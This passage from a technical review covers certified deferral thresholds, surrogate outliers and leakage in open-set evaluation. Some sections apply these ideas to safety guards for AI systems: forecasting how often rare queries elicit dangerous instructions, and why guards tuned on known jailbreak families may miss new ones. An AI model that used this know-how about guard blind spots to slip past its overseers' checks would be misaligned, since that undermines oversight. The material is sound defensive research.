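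Reversing the sign would probably not have been enough to meet the target. Kotte explains that the rule limits errors as a share of *all* cases, including deferred ones, so the error rate among the cases the AI answers can be well above 10%. The target in Basu's test limits errors in the same way.

Kotte also tried a monitor with full feedback, which lets the system answer only at confidence levels it has certified using past outcomes. It never exceeded the 10% target on the 16 transfers, but only because it certified nothing and deferred on every case. With an attainable target of 40%, one model that moved from news to social media answered 56% of cases and stayed within the limit.

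Kotte reports that the study's original run gave better results for gradual change. When the later part of a dataset served as the test data, a fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 configurations, while the adaptive threshold missed in only one.

### Guarantees that hold at any time

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, describe a hospital that runs its own medical model and keeps training it on new cases. Under its contract, at most 5% of the answers the hospital releases may fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and guideline citations. A guarantee on the long-run average is not enough, because a cluster of failures in the first weeks would break the contract.

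Their method runs a betting test like Kotte's, with a separate imaginary gambler for each of 15 thresholds. If a threshold is unsafe, its gambler is unlikely to become rich however long the game lasts. The hospital can therefore check the results after every answer without weakening the test. The system uses the loosest threshold whose gambler has become rich enough, and it defers on everything until there is one.

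The method needs the automatic check's verdict on every proposed answer, including those the system withholds, because gamblers at looser thresholds bet on those too. If the verdict arrives before release, the hospital could withhold every answer that fails, so the method is most useful when the verdict comes later. Khosravi and Huo also assume that looser thresholds have higher error rates and that these rates drift only within known limits.

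Under these assumptions, their bound on the error rate among released answers holds simultaneously at all times with a chosen probability. The bound is the target error rate plus an allowance for drift and a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers released. The margin is large at first, so the first released answer could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

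Khosravi and Huo compared ten methods on 480 streams of questions from eight benchmarks, 160 streams in an adversarial order, and 10,300 rounds with models that were still learning. Only their method both kept to its error limit and continued to release answers in every setting. But it cannot protect patients from a danger that the automatic check doesn't cover.

### When every available answer is wrong

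Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, accept that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts and measure how often certified thresholds fail under them. They use language models that choose from a list of options, such as the topic of a news story or the purpose of a bank customer's message. They set thresholds on familiar tasks, in most cases adding two other datasets to imitate a shift, and test them on nine shifted datasets with three training runs for each model, which gives 27 tests. The table shows how many tests exceeded a 10% error target.

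| Deferral method | Model with 0.6 billion parameters | Model with 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Certified threshold on a learned uncertainty score | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Certified threshold on the probability of the top option | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Answer only if a conformal prediction set contains one option | 14 of 27 | 9 of 27 |

The first two rows use the same certification procedure, so the difference between them comes from the score. The top option's probability is not comparable between lists of 4 and 77 options, and the learned score accounts for the number of options. Conformal sets control a different error rate, so some failures are unsurprising.

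Saeed and colleagues also tried applying a separate threshold, meant to be stricter, to unfamiliar inputs. This changed little, partly because the threshold they had certified on the imitation shifts was often no stricter than the ordinary one. Bank messages and financial news were too hard for any threshold to help, since even the 5% of decisions about which the smaller model was most confident were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

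A separate test removed the correct option from each list, so the system should have deferred every time. The full method deferred on 40% of these cases with the smaller model and 41% with the larger one, and answered the rest incorrectly. With the larger model, the deferral rate ranged from 14% to 72% across training runs.

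## Substitutes for the missing cases

Developers who have no dangerous examples can use *surrogate unknowns*, which are examples they make, collect or set aside to stand in for the missing cases. Surrogates can help train a score, adjust its settings or choose its threshold. In each case, the developers assume that real dangers resemble the surrogates in whatever way the score measures, and they cannot confirm this with benign data.

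### Random noise and perturbed inputs

The easiest substitute to make for an unfamiliar photograph is an image of random static. A developer who tunes a detector on static assumes that the settings that separate static from photographs will also separate unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tried a milder version by distorting ordinary images with noise and training a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on them. The classifier quickly memorised the noise and detected other unfamiliar images no better than before.

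Adversarial perturbation stays closer to the familiar images. One standard method shifts every pixel slightly up or down, whichever raises the classifier's error. A developer who uses the results as substitutes assumes that unfamiliar inputs lie just outside the familiar ones, in the directions that raise the error most. But a perturbed photograph of a cat still shows a cat, and a detector trained to detect the perturbation may accept a clean photograph of an animal absent from its training data.

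For the assistant, shuffled words could serve as the equivalent of static. A guard tuned to flag them might still let through a fluent request for attack code.

### Real outliers from other collections

Hendrycks and colleagues had more success with real images. Their method, *outlier exposure*, trains a classifier on its usual task and also penalises it for giving any class a higher probability than the others on images from a separate collection of outliers. A ten-class classifier should give each class 10% for such an image. For classifiers of small photographs, the outliers came from 80 million images gathered from the web, excluding any that appeared in the familiar data.

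At a catch rate of 95%, outlier exposure cut the average false-alarm rate from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100. The test outliers came from collections not used in training. The training outliers did not have to look much like the test outliers. For example, a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis. These false-alarm rates show that the score improved, but they use the version of FPR95 that sets the threshold with the test outliers. A developer without those outliers would still have to find the threshold.

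Outlier exposure assumes that the collection of outliers is broad enough for real dangers to fall on the same side of the boundary as the outliers. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) illustrates the risk with points on a plane. A classifier trained to separate normal points from outliers did well when the outliers surrounded the normal points. It did badly when they came mostly from one side, because there were too few on the other side to close the boundary there. Methods that draw a compact region around the normal points worked in both cases. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) adds that developers must clean the collection. If cats are a familiar class and the outliers include cats, training lowers the classifier's confidence when it correctly identifies a cat.

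Koch, Riess and Köhler (2023), in *LORD*, measured how much of the benefit carries over to new classes by extending Günther and colleagues' face-recognition experiment to six kinds of classifier and more datasets. Training with known unknowns improved results by up to 30% when the tests included new pictures from the same background classes. The gain was generally smaller when every unknown class in the test was new. A team that tests its guard on new examples of the attacks it trained on is therefore likely to see a larger improvement than it would get against a new kind of attack.

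Developers can also generate outliers. Koch and colleagues used a technique called mixup, averaging a model's internal features for examples from different familiar classes. They found that the blends were an excellent substitute for real background data, though the researchers had to filter out any that landed inside another familiar class. Because the blends lie between familiar classes, they poorly represent a danger that lies beyond all of them.

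Moon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition*, found that a classifier could easily distinguish a standard image generator's fakes from familiar classes. They therefore trained a second network to imitate the classifier's internal features, which produced fakes that the classifier misclassified as familiar. Training the classifier to reject these fakes outright would have conflicted with its ordinary training, so they trained it only to be less confident about them. They argue that no single set of fakes can represent all unknowns, because unknowns differ so much in difficulty.

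### Holding familiar classes out of training

Mondal and colleagues use no outside data. Their method treats some of the familiar classes as unknown. For a classifier with *n* classes, it works as follows.

1. Pick *M* classes at random, set them aside and train a new copy of the classifier on the remaining *n* − *M*. The copy has never seen the classes set aside, so they are unfamiliar to it.
2. Repeat this with different random choices. On CIFAR-10, the researchers made ten copies for each value of *M*.
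3. For each copy, draw several balanced tuning sets, half from the classes it knows and half from those it doesn't.
4. Search for the detector settings with the best average AUROC over all copies and tuning sets. Averaging keeps one lucky choice of classes from deciding the result.
5. Do all of this for several values of *M*, draw fresh tuning sets, and keep the *M* whose settings do best on them.
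6. Apply those settings to the original classifier, which knows all *n* classes.

If *M* is too small, the detector gets few examples of what an outsider can look like, and if *M* is too large, the copies stop resembling the classifier that the developer will deploy. The researchers tried values from 1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 and from 50 to 300 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The value usually made little difference, but the fifth step does not always find the best one. For one detector on ImageNet, it selected 150, which gave an average AUROC of 0.864 on the test images, while 50 would have given 0.873.

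The researchers compared this method with tuning on static and on perturbed images, using five detectors that work on a network's internal activations. The table shows how often held-out classes gave the highest AUROC of the three, out of 12 tests on the two CIFAR collections and 15 on ImageNet and a 200-class subset of it.

| Detector | Settings to tune | Best on CIFAR, of 12 | Best on ImageNet, of 15 |
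|---|---|---|---|
| PLF (reshapes activations with a bent line) | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| VRA (drops low activations, raises middling ones, caps high ones) | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| KNN (distance to nearby training images) | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| ReAct (caps high activations) | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| ASH (keeps only the strongest activations) | 1 | 4 | 0 |

PLF showed the clearest gains from held-out classes. On the 200-class subset, its average AUROC was 0.87 with held-out classes, 0.82 with static and 0.80 with perturbed images. On CIFAR-100, PLF tuned on static was barely better than chance at detecting handwritten digits, and held-out classes raised its AUROC from 0.52 to 0.79. Mondal and colleagues suggest that a detector with many settings can fit the peculiarities of static or of a perturbation. A detector with one setting is less able to do this, so the surrogate matters less. KNN's six wins on CIFAR-10 were all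 by less than 0.001, and perturbed images were usually the better choice for ASH.

For PLF and VRA on ImageNet, though, static gave the best results on close-up pictures of textures in five of six tests, perhaps because textures look more like static than other photographs do. If so, a surrogate helps most with unknowns that resemble it.

The choice of surrogate can also determine which detector looks best. When the detectors were tuned on static, ASH had a higher average AUROC than VRA on CIFAR-10, 0.78 against 0.74. When they were tuned on perturbed images, VRA scored higher, 0.89 against 0.81. Rankings also change with the set of real outliers used for tuning, so a published ranking partly reflects how well each detector suits the tuning set.

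They also compared tuning on held-out classes with tuning on the real outliers that the OpenOOD benchmark supplies. On the two ImageNet tasks, held-out classes gave the higher AUROC in eight of ten comparisons on unfamiliar images close to the familiar ones, though mostly by small margins. On more distant images, the real outliers gave the higher AUROC in all ten comparisons, by up to 3.4 points. Mondal and colleagues had hoped that a detector tuned on the hard, nearby cases would handle distant ones too, and these results only partly support this. Some of the real outliers' advantage may come from leakage, the subject of the next section, because OpenOOD took them from a collection that also supplied test images.

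The method is expensive, since it needed 50 retrained networks for CIFAR-10 alone. Few developers could retrain a large language model that often.

### Why a higher AUROC does not settle the threshold

Mondal and colleagues compare the tuning methods by AUROC, and most work on surrogates likewise trains or tunes a score and then reports how well it ranks cases, which gives little information about how any particular threshold performs. The copies in their method may also score inputs on a different scale from the deployed network, so developers cannot simply reuse the copies' threshold along with their settings. They would still need to set the threshold for the final network on benign data, and they would not know what share of real dangers it catches.

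A study of radio signals shows how much ranking and threshold can differ. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted a small language model to recognise how a transmitter encodes information. They made surrogates without retraining by changing the list of possible answers. The model saw each familiar signal twice, once with a list of half the classes that included the right one, and once with the other half, when the correct answer was "unknown".

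The hardest of their four tests, by number of signal types held out, kept five of the 11 types truly unseen. In that test, the model had the highest AUROC of the methods compared, 0.82, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar signals, it also accepted 90% of the unseen ones. A specialised network with an AUROC of 0.80 accepted only 31% of them.

The surrogate task contributed to this failure. The researchers chose which version of the model to keep based on its performance on half-lists, where it was already close to perfect. With the full list, that version still misclassified over a third of one familiar signal type and gave those signals very low scores. Accepting 95% of familiar signals therefore required a threshold so low that most unseen signals passed too.

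### When a held-out class resembles a real danger

Good performance on surrogates may also reflect a shortcut. The radio model could pass the half-list test by finding the closest familiar class and checking whether it was on the list. At deployment every familiar class is on the list, so a model using this shortcut would never answer "unknown". Zhang and colleagues trained some versions from random starting weights and others from a model that had already learned language. Both kinds correctly answered "unknown" on about 98% of the half-lists that lacked the right class, so a developer who looked only at the surrogates could not have told them apart. On truly unseen signals, however, the versions without language training had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.66, while those with it had 0.93 and 0.90.

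A held-out class can be harder to detect when a similar class remains in the training data. One unseen signal type, 8PSK, encodes data in eight phases of a radio wave, and a close relative, QPSK, uses four. When QPSK was among the familiar classes, the model classified 98.8% of 8PSK signals as QPSK, and the AUROC for detecting 8PSK was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. When the researchers held out QPSK as well, the AUROC rose to 0.90. A random choice of held-out classes can therefore make a detector look excellent or useless, and a real danger may resemble something benign as closely as 8PSK resembles QPSK.

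Held-out classes also come from the same cameras, websites and labellers as the familiar ones, so they are reasonable stand-ins for a new animal in a wildlife survey but poor ones for a cracked lens. With text, developers who have some known attacks should hold out whole families, or groups that share an origin or method. If they set aside a random tenth of their jailbreak prompts, the training data will still contain near-copies of most of them. Holding out an entire technique better imitates the arrival of a new one, but it assumes that future techniques will differ from the old ones about as much as the old ones differ from one another, and an attacker who studies the guard has every reason to look for one that differs more.

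When the system should defer because of harm, holding out *benign* classes can even be counterproductive. Suppose the assistant's developers set aside all requests about gardening and tune the guard to flag them. They have taught it to react to new subjects. It will then raise false alarms when users discover a new hobby, and may still miss a dangerous request on a familiar subject. (For agents, developers can instead use the mistakes of a deliberately weakened agent, as a later section describes.)

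### Extrapolating the tail of the scores

Developers can use extreme value theory to estimate the probability of events rarer than any in their sample. The method relies on the result that, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. A developer can fit such a distribution to the highest observed scores and use it to estimate the probability of even higher ones.

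Suppose 1% of benign scores lie above 10, and exceed it by 1 on average. If the excess follows an exponential curve, the simplest member of the family, the share of benign scores above 10 + *w* is 1% × e⁻ʷ. A threshold of 14.6 then gives a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. But if the tail is somewhat heavier, with a shape parameter of 0.2 instead of 0 and the same average excess, the rate at 14.6 is about one in 4,600. A sample of 10,000 requests contains only about 100 scores above 10, barely enough to tell the two shapes apart. Conformal methods avoid this assumption but need at least 9,999 benign cases for a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. Neither approach shows what scores dangerous requests receive.

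Early uses of this idea in image recognition dealt with unknowns more directly. OpenMax, from 2016, records the average internal activations for each class and fits an extreme value curve to the distances of the training examples farthest from that average. If a new image is unusually far from the average of its predicted class, OpenMax moves some of that class's score to an extra "unknown" class. The extreme value machine, which did well on strangers' faces in the experiment by Günther and colleagues, fits its curves to the distances between each example and its nearest neighbours from other classes. The boundary it draws around a class therefore depends on which other classes the developer has. Both methods assume that unknowns lie far from familiar examples in the network's features, so they fail on an unknown that the network places in the middle of a familiar class.

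Oza and Patel (2019), in *C2AE*, used tail curves to set the threshold itself. Their network learns to redraw an image accurately when told its true class and badly when told a wrong one. The errors with wrong labels serve as surrogates for unknown images, because no label is right for those. The method fits one curve to the largest errors with correct labels and another to the smallest errors with wrong ones, and picks the threshold τ that minimises

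(1 − *p*) · P(correct-label error > τ) + *p* · P(wrong-label error < τ),

where *p* is the share of unknown images that the developer expects. On photographs of house numbers, the simulated errors were a good approximation to those of real unknowns. The threshold still depends on a guess at *p*, as Chow-style rules for mixed traffic do, and it will be too lenient for an unknown image that the network happens to redraw well.

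A more recent use, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), concerns language models at scale. A model's answers vary, so a query that fails to produce harmful instructions once may produce them on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues call the chance of success on each attempt the query's *elicitation probability*. These probabilities differ even among test queries that have all failed, and the highest of them indicate what a larger set of queries would contain.

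Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches. The researchers assume that for large *n*

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* · *n*^(−β),

and estimate the constants *C* and β from the ten most successful queries in the test set. For example, suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the top one in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The logarithm has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the top query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the top one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failure at all, while a deployment of 100,000 should include a query that works about one time in ten.

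Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. Fitting a bell curve to the scores of all the queries underestimated it 72% of the time.

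This is good evidence that failures too rare to appear in a test can still be predicted from it. But the surrogates here are weaker examples of the danger itself, so the developers must already know what to ask about. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If one user in a million tries a trick that none of the 900 test queries used, the ten highest probabilities will not reflect it. The researchers note that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, which their experiments did not cover.

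### Unlabelled traffic that contains a few dangerous cases

Once a system is running, its traffic may include real dangerous cases that nobody has labelled. Unlike the other substitutes, this traffic carries information about the dangers the system meets. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) shows how to use it by training a classifier to distinguish a sample of only benign cases from the unlabelled traffic, as if everything unlabelled were dangerous.

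Most of the unlabelled cases are benign, so this sounds like a mistake, but in principle it produces exactly the right ranking. If *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are again the densities of benign and dangerous requests, and π is the share of dangerous ones, the unlabelled traffic has density (1 − π)*p*(*x*) + π*q*(*x*). Dividing by *p*(*x*) gives

(1 − π) + π · *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*).

The best possible rule ranks requests by the ratio *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). Multiplying this ratio by π and adding a constant doesn't change the order. If 10% of traffic is dangerous, a request 50 times as typical of dangerous traffic as of benign traffic gets a value of 5.9, and one equally typical of both gets 1. The developer doesn't need to know π, as long as it isn't zero. With enough data, the method can find dangerous requests that look ordinary individually, because requests of that form become more common than they would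 be in benign traffic alone.

When dangerous requests are rare, comparing unlabelled traffic with benign traffic reveals little about them. Suppose a proportion π of requests is dangerous, with π equal to one in 1,000, and a certain phrasing appears in 0.1% of benign requests but 10% of dangerous ones. It would appear about ten times in 10,000 benign requests and about 11 times in 10,000 unlabelled ones. Chance variation is much larger than this difference, and the developer would need roughly 860,000 requests in each sample before the expected difference reached two standard deviations. Blanchard and colleagues prove a corresponding bound. At a fixed false-alarm rate, if the learned rule flags a share of unlabelled traffic that is 0.1 percentage points below the best achievable, its catch rate can fall short by 1/π times as much. Here that is 100 percentage points, so the bound doesn't guarantee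 that the rule will catch any dangerous requests.

Their experiments show the same decline. The table gives average AUROCs over 18 datasets for a density rule fitted only to benign cases, the classifier trained on unlabelled data, and a hybrid that adds evenly scattered artificial points to the unlabelled data.

| Share of novel cases in the unlabelled data | Benign data only | Benign against unlabelled | Hybrid |
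|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 0% | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

With no novel cases, the classifier is separating two samples of the same kind of case, so it can do no better than chance. The hybrid performs less badly because its artificial points move it back towards the benign-only rule, but it also takes on that rule's assumption that danger is spread evenly. These datasets were small, and larger samples would help at any prevalence above zero. But even 10% is far higher than the prevalence of dangerous cases in most deployed systems.

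Developers cannot easily check which row they are in. Blanchard and colleagues show that a developer can derive a lower limit on π from the two samples, and so can sometimes conclude that the traffic contains novel cases. They also prove that, for continuous data and without further assumptions, there is no useful upper limit, because novel cases can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from benign ones.

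Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, try to raise the proportion of unfamiliar images by filtering the traffic first. They calculate how a trained classifier would change if it learned from its own prediction for each unlabelled image. They then find the direction in which these changes vary most, and treat the images that stand out along it as candidate outliers. Finally, they train a second classifier to separate the candidates from familiar images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it missed 1.88% of unfamiliar images at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 7.80% for the best earlier method of this type.

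Their guarantees require the unlabelled traffic to differ enough from the familiar data, which becomes less likely as dangerous cases become rarer. Rarity also makes the filter's selections less accurate. If 95% of familiar cases fall below the filter's threshold, 10,000 requests containing ten dangerous ones would yield about 500 benign candidates. Even if the filter caught all ten, 98% of the "outliers" used to train the second classifier would be harmless.

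Both methods also assume that benign traffic has not changed since the developers collected the clean sample. If the assistant has just launched in a new country, the largest difference between the two samples may be that country's spelling and place names. The classifier will then learn to flag requests that contain them, and the few dangerous requests will have little influence on its ranking.

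## Leakage in open-set evaluation

After choosing a score and a threshold, with or without surrogates, developers still need to test how the system handles new kinds of danger. They usually run an *open-set evaluation*. The tester mixes new examples of familiar classes, the knowns, with examples from outside the task, the unknowns, and counts how often the system handles the knowns and defers on the unknowns. *Leakage* is any route by which information about the test unknowns reaches the model, the score or the threshold before the test, and it makes the result an unreliable guide to how the system will handle new dangers.

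Leakage can make a system look better than it is, but some leaks make a good system look much worse. The table groups leaks by where the information enters.

| Where information enters | Example | Effect on the measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and settings | The tester chooses them by looking at the test unknowns | Too good |
| Detector's fitting data | The data still contain the "unknown" class | Too bad |
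| Test images | "Unknown" images show objects the model knows | Too bad, especially for good detectors |
| Division into groups | One individual is among both the knowns and the unknowns | Either |
| Pretraining | The model met the unknown classes before it learned its task | Either |

### Choosing thresholds and settings on the test unknowns

FPR95-OOD, the false-alarm rate at a catch rate of 95%, always has this leak because the evaluator uses the test cases that must be caught to set a threshold that catches 95% of them. Similarly, a team with 20 dangerous test requests can always catch 18 of them by setting the threshold just below the 18th-highest score, but it won't know how many of the next 20 it would catch.

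AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but a team can still use the test unknowns to choose a detector or its settings. Suppose a team tries 20 detectors on the same 100 dangerous cases, and each has a true detection rate of 50%. If the detectors' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will catch about 59 of the 100 cases on average, so reporting that result would overstate the detector's true rate by about nine percentage points.

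Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed using three datasets instead of two: one of familiar images, one of unknowns for tuning the detector, and one of different unknowns for the test. They found that the older two-dataset tests gave overly optimistic results.

Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, repeated the exercise with more collections of unknowns. They tuned each detector on each collection in turn and measured its AUROC on all the others. One detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average for each class, was among the best when tuned on the test unknowns but gave unstable results when tuned on something else. As with the surrogates in the previous section, the best tuning set depended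 on what the detector had to find. Their own detector, which has no settings to tune, did well in both kinds of test. It still needs a threshold, though, and they tested that only in the supplement, using the familiar images to set it.

They also found that the images in two popular cropped test sets had a black frame two pixels wide. With one network trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN, a tuned detector, scored AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.95 on the framed images, but 0.89 and 0.88 after the frames were removed. Part of its score apparently came from detecting the frames. The frame didn't help every detector, but the result shows that a difference in how two image collections were prepared can raise a detector's score without making it better at spotting unfamiliar objects.

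Kasım, Boult and colleagues (2024), in *Watchlist Challenge*, tested the effect of setting thresholds on data other than the test set. Entrants had to recognise 1,000 people in surveillance-style photographs of students on a Colorado campus and ignore everyone else. The organisers normally set thresholds on the test images, as is common. For comparison, they also set thresholds on separate validation images, aiming for the same number of false identifications per image, and applied them to the test images. That number barely changed for some systems but changed considerably for others, whose performance differed greatly as a result.

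Some of that instability has causes other than removing the leak. The validation images came mostly from the same photo sessions as the watch-list pictures, while the test images came from other sessions where possible. Some entrants had also trained on the validation images. One of their systems did very well on validation but much worse on the test, and the organisers suspected overfitting.

### An "unknown" class in the fitting data

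In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a leak with the opposite effect while testing a detector on a collection of documents. The detector switches off random parts of a classifier, records how its internal state changes, and measures how far the pattern of changes is from the patterns for familiar documents. Its AUROC was 0.326, far worse than guessing.

The fault was in the test, which used memos as the unknown class because they closely resembled the known classes. But the classifier had trained on memos, and the detector's fitting data still contained them. When Balachandran removed the memos, retrained the classifier and refitted the detector, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Two standard detectors also improved, from 0.555 to 0.937 and from 0.634 to 0.924. The AUROC was 0.936 when Balachandran kept the original classifier but used advertisements, which it had never seen,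 as the unknown class.

This leak makes results look worse because a detector of this type learns what is normal from its fitting data. If those data include memos, the detector correctly accepts memos as normal, but the tester counts each accepted memo as a miss. If memos scored like any other familiar document, the AUROC would be about 0.5. It drops below that when the leaked class is more typical than the average known document. For example, memos might share a standard layout and lie near the centre of the familiar data, while letters and forms vary more. The detector would then usually score a random memo as less anomalous than a random known document.

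A detector can have an AUROC above 0.5 on a leaked class at the edge of the familiar data. When Balachandran deliberately leaked image classes in 20 later experiments, the better of two standard detectors had AUROCs from 0.25 to 0.78.

The same mistake could happen with a guard that learns only from safe prompts. If the "safe" collection contains unnoticed examples of the jailbreak used in the test, the guard will treat that jailbreak as ordinary. Its developers might then reject a method that would have worked with clean data.

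### A test for that leak

Balachandran turned the odd pattern in the document results into a check that needs no retraining of the network:

1. Train a simple linear classifier, using labels, to separate the supposed unknowns from the knowns on the basis of the network's internal features.
2. Fit two standard detectors on the familiar data alone, and take the higher of their AUROCs.
3. Suspect a leak if the linear classifier's AUROC is at least 0.95 and the detectors' is below 0.65.

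A network that trained on a class has usually learned to tell it apart from the others, so a classifier with labels can separate it almost perfectly. Detectors without labels fail on it because they learned it as part of what is normal. A new class that is merely difficult should be harder to separate even with labels. For example, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on online posts about Mac hardware, but the linear classifier reached only 0.88, so the check correctly found no leak.

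Balachandran tried the check in 52 settings, using four image classifiers.

| Setting | Number | Leak present? | Leak reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained class is called unknown and stays in the fitting data | 20 | Yes | 18 |
| The same network and class, with the class removed from the fitting data | 20 | No | 0 |
| The unknowns come from a different image collection | 12 | No | 1 |

The sensitivity was therefore 18/20 and the specificity 31/32. Both missed leaks involved cats, which the detectors scored as rather unusual even after fitting on them. The false alarm came from a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as the unknowns. CIFAR-10's broad categories overlap with CIFAR-100's narrower ones, so the images were hard for the detectors even though nothing had leaked.

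Balachandran gives 95% intervals of 70% to 97% for sensitivity and 84% to 99% for specificity, but these are probably too narrow because the 52 settings share only four networks and are not independent. A further audit of 24 standard pairings of known and unknown images produced one alarm, for the same CIFAR pair. This is encouraging, but half of those pairings were already among the 52 settings.

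The check was also unreliable on the leak that prompted it. Balachandran recommends applying it to the features in the network's second-to-last layer, but it flagged the memos there in only two of five training runs. The leak showed clearly in the features that the original detector used, but in an image experiment with that kind of feature, the check wrongly reported a leak in three of five clean settings.

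It is more reliable to remove the suspect class from the fitting data and refit the detector. In all 20 matched pairs, this raised the better detector's AUROC to at least 0.81. But this requires access to the fitting data, and if those data are labelled, an auditor can more easily search them for the class. Neither check can detect the other leaks in the table. For instance, choosing a threshold on the test unknowns does not affect either AUROC.

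Balachandran also retracted a finding because of a similar circularity. An earlier version of the study reported that the gap between the linear classifier and the detectors widened as the unknowns came closer to the knowns, with a correlation of −0.79. But it measured closeness with a detector's own results, so it was largely correlating a quantity with itself. With an independent measure of closeness, the correlation was −0.035.

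### Familiar objects in the test images

Test unknowns can also contain objects from known classes without anyone having noticed. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the main collections that researchers use as unknowns for ImageNet classifiers. They found objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57% of those from Species and 25.6% of those from Textures. The cleanest collections were a set of plant photographs, at 2.5%, and OpenImage-O, at 4.9%.

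Some of these errors come from the category names. Places has a class called "hayfield", for example, and ImageNet has one called "hay". Others depend on what else is in the picture. Table knives are not an ImageNet class but plates are, and photographs of table knives often include a plate.

Such errors limit the performance a test can measure. If 57% of the "unknown" images are really familiar, a perfect detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will accept 95% of them, and the test will record a miss rate of 54%. The errors can lower the scores of better classifiers more. In one picture of an empty desert road, a strong classifier confidently recognised a roadside pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the test counted this as a miss. A weaker classifier recognised nothing, and the test counted its rejection of the image as correct. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's recorded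 misses were images containing a familiar object.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner collection, NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. They chose varied and difficult classes, since nobody can draw a random sample of everything a classifier might encounter. The catch rate on NINCO therefore does not estimate the catch rate on unknowns in general.

The rule that one familiar object makes an image familiar suits a classifier that only has to name something in the picture, but it would be the wrong rule for detecting harm. A long request that contains nine ordinary programming questions and one request for attack code is dangerous even though the other nine are familiar. Someone cleaning a test set for a guard should therefore keep such mixed requests among the dangerous cases.

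Labelling errors also put unknown cases among the known ones. Most of these tests use ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as the known cases, but a recent relabelling project could not assign 2,597 of them to any class. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) re-examined these images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, using image searches and descriptions written by an AI model. They concluded that 655 showed something outside the 1,000 classes, 962 showed an object from one of the classes, and 980 were too ambiguous to decide. Even among the 474 images that the earlier annotators had placed outside ImageNet, 41.6% contained an object from one of its classes, so a single round of human checking is not enough.

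The 655 misplaced images matter most for small false-alarm budgets. A 5% budget on 50,000 images allows 2,500 false alarms, so a few hundred mislabelled unknowns among them would move the threshold only slightly. A 0.1% budget allows only 50, so the 50 most suspicious images determine the threshold. If many of those are really unknowns, the threshold will be too lenient.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also turned the 655 images into a test set. Because these images went through the same collection process as the knowns, a detector can't rely on giveaways like the black frames. Every combination of classifier and detector they tried missed at least 51% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. But these images had fooled ImageNet's original labellers, and more than half show a close relative of a familiar class, so most unknowns should be easier to detect.

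### One animal under two names

Splitting data at random can put the same individual on both sides of the split. In *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification*, BC, Chaudhary and Nepal (2026) built a system that recognises cattle from photographs of their muzzles, whose ridges are distinctive, like fingerprints. The system should name enrolled animals and reject strangers. The researchers set the threshold to let through 0.1% of photographs of strangers and measured the share of photographs of enrolled animals that the system identified correctly.

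An early version of their test gave 23.8%, with a spread of 20.9 percentage points. After they corrected the procedure, their two models reached 93.6% and 96.1%. They blame three defects for the early result:

- They had redrawn the line between known and unknown animals after training, so the model had already trained on some of the "strangers".
- They had chosen which version of the model to keep by its results on the test photographs.
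- The public database listed some animals twice, under different names.

BC and colleagues corrected all three together, so they can't say how much each contributed. The first two would normally make a system look better, which suggests that the duplicates were the main reason it looked worse. An animal enrolled under one name and used as a stranger under another will match its own enrolled pictures almost perfectly, and a threshold strict enough to reject it will also reject many enrolled animals.

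One such animal can be enough to distort the results at a target as strict as 0.1%. The corrected test had 75 strangers with about 19 photographs each, or roughly 1,400 in total, so the one or two highest scores set the threshold. The results would therefore have varied widely depending on whether a duplicate appeared among both the known animals and the strangers. The researchers eventually removed 19 of the original 268 identities as duplicates, along with their 280 photographs.

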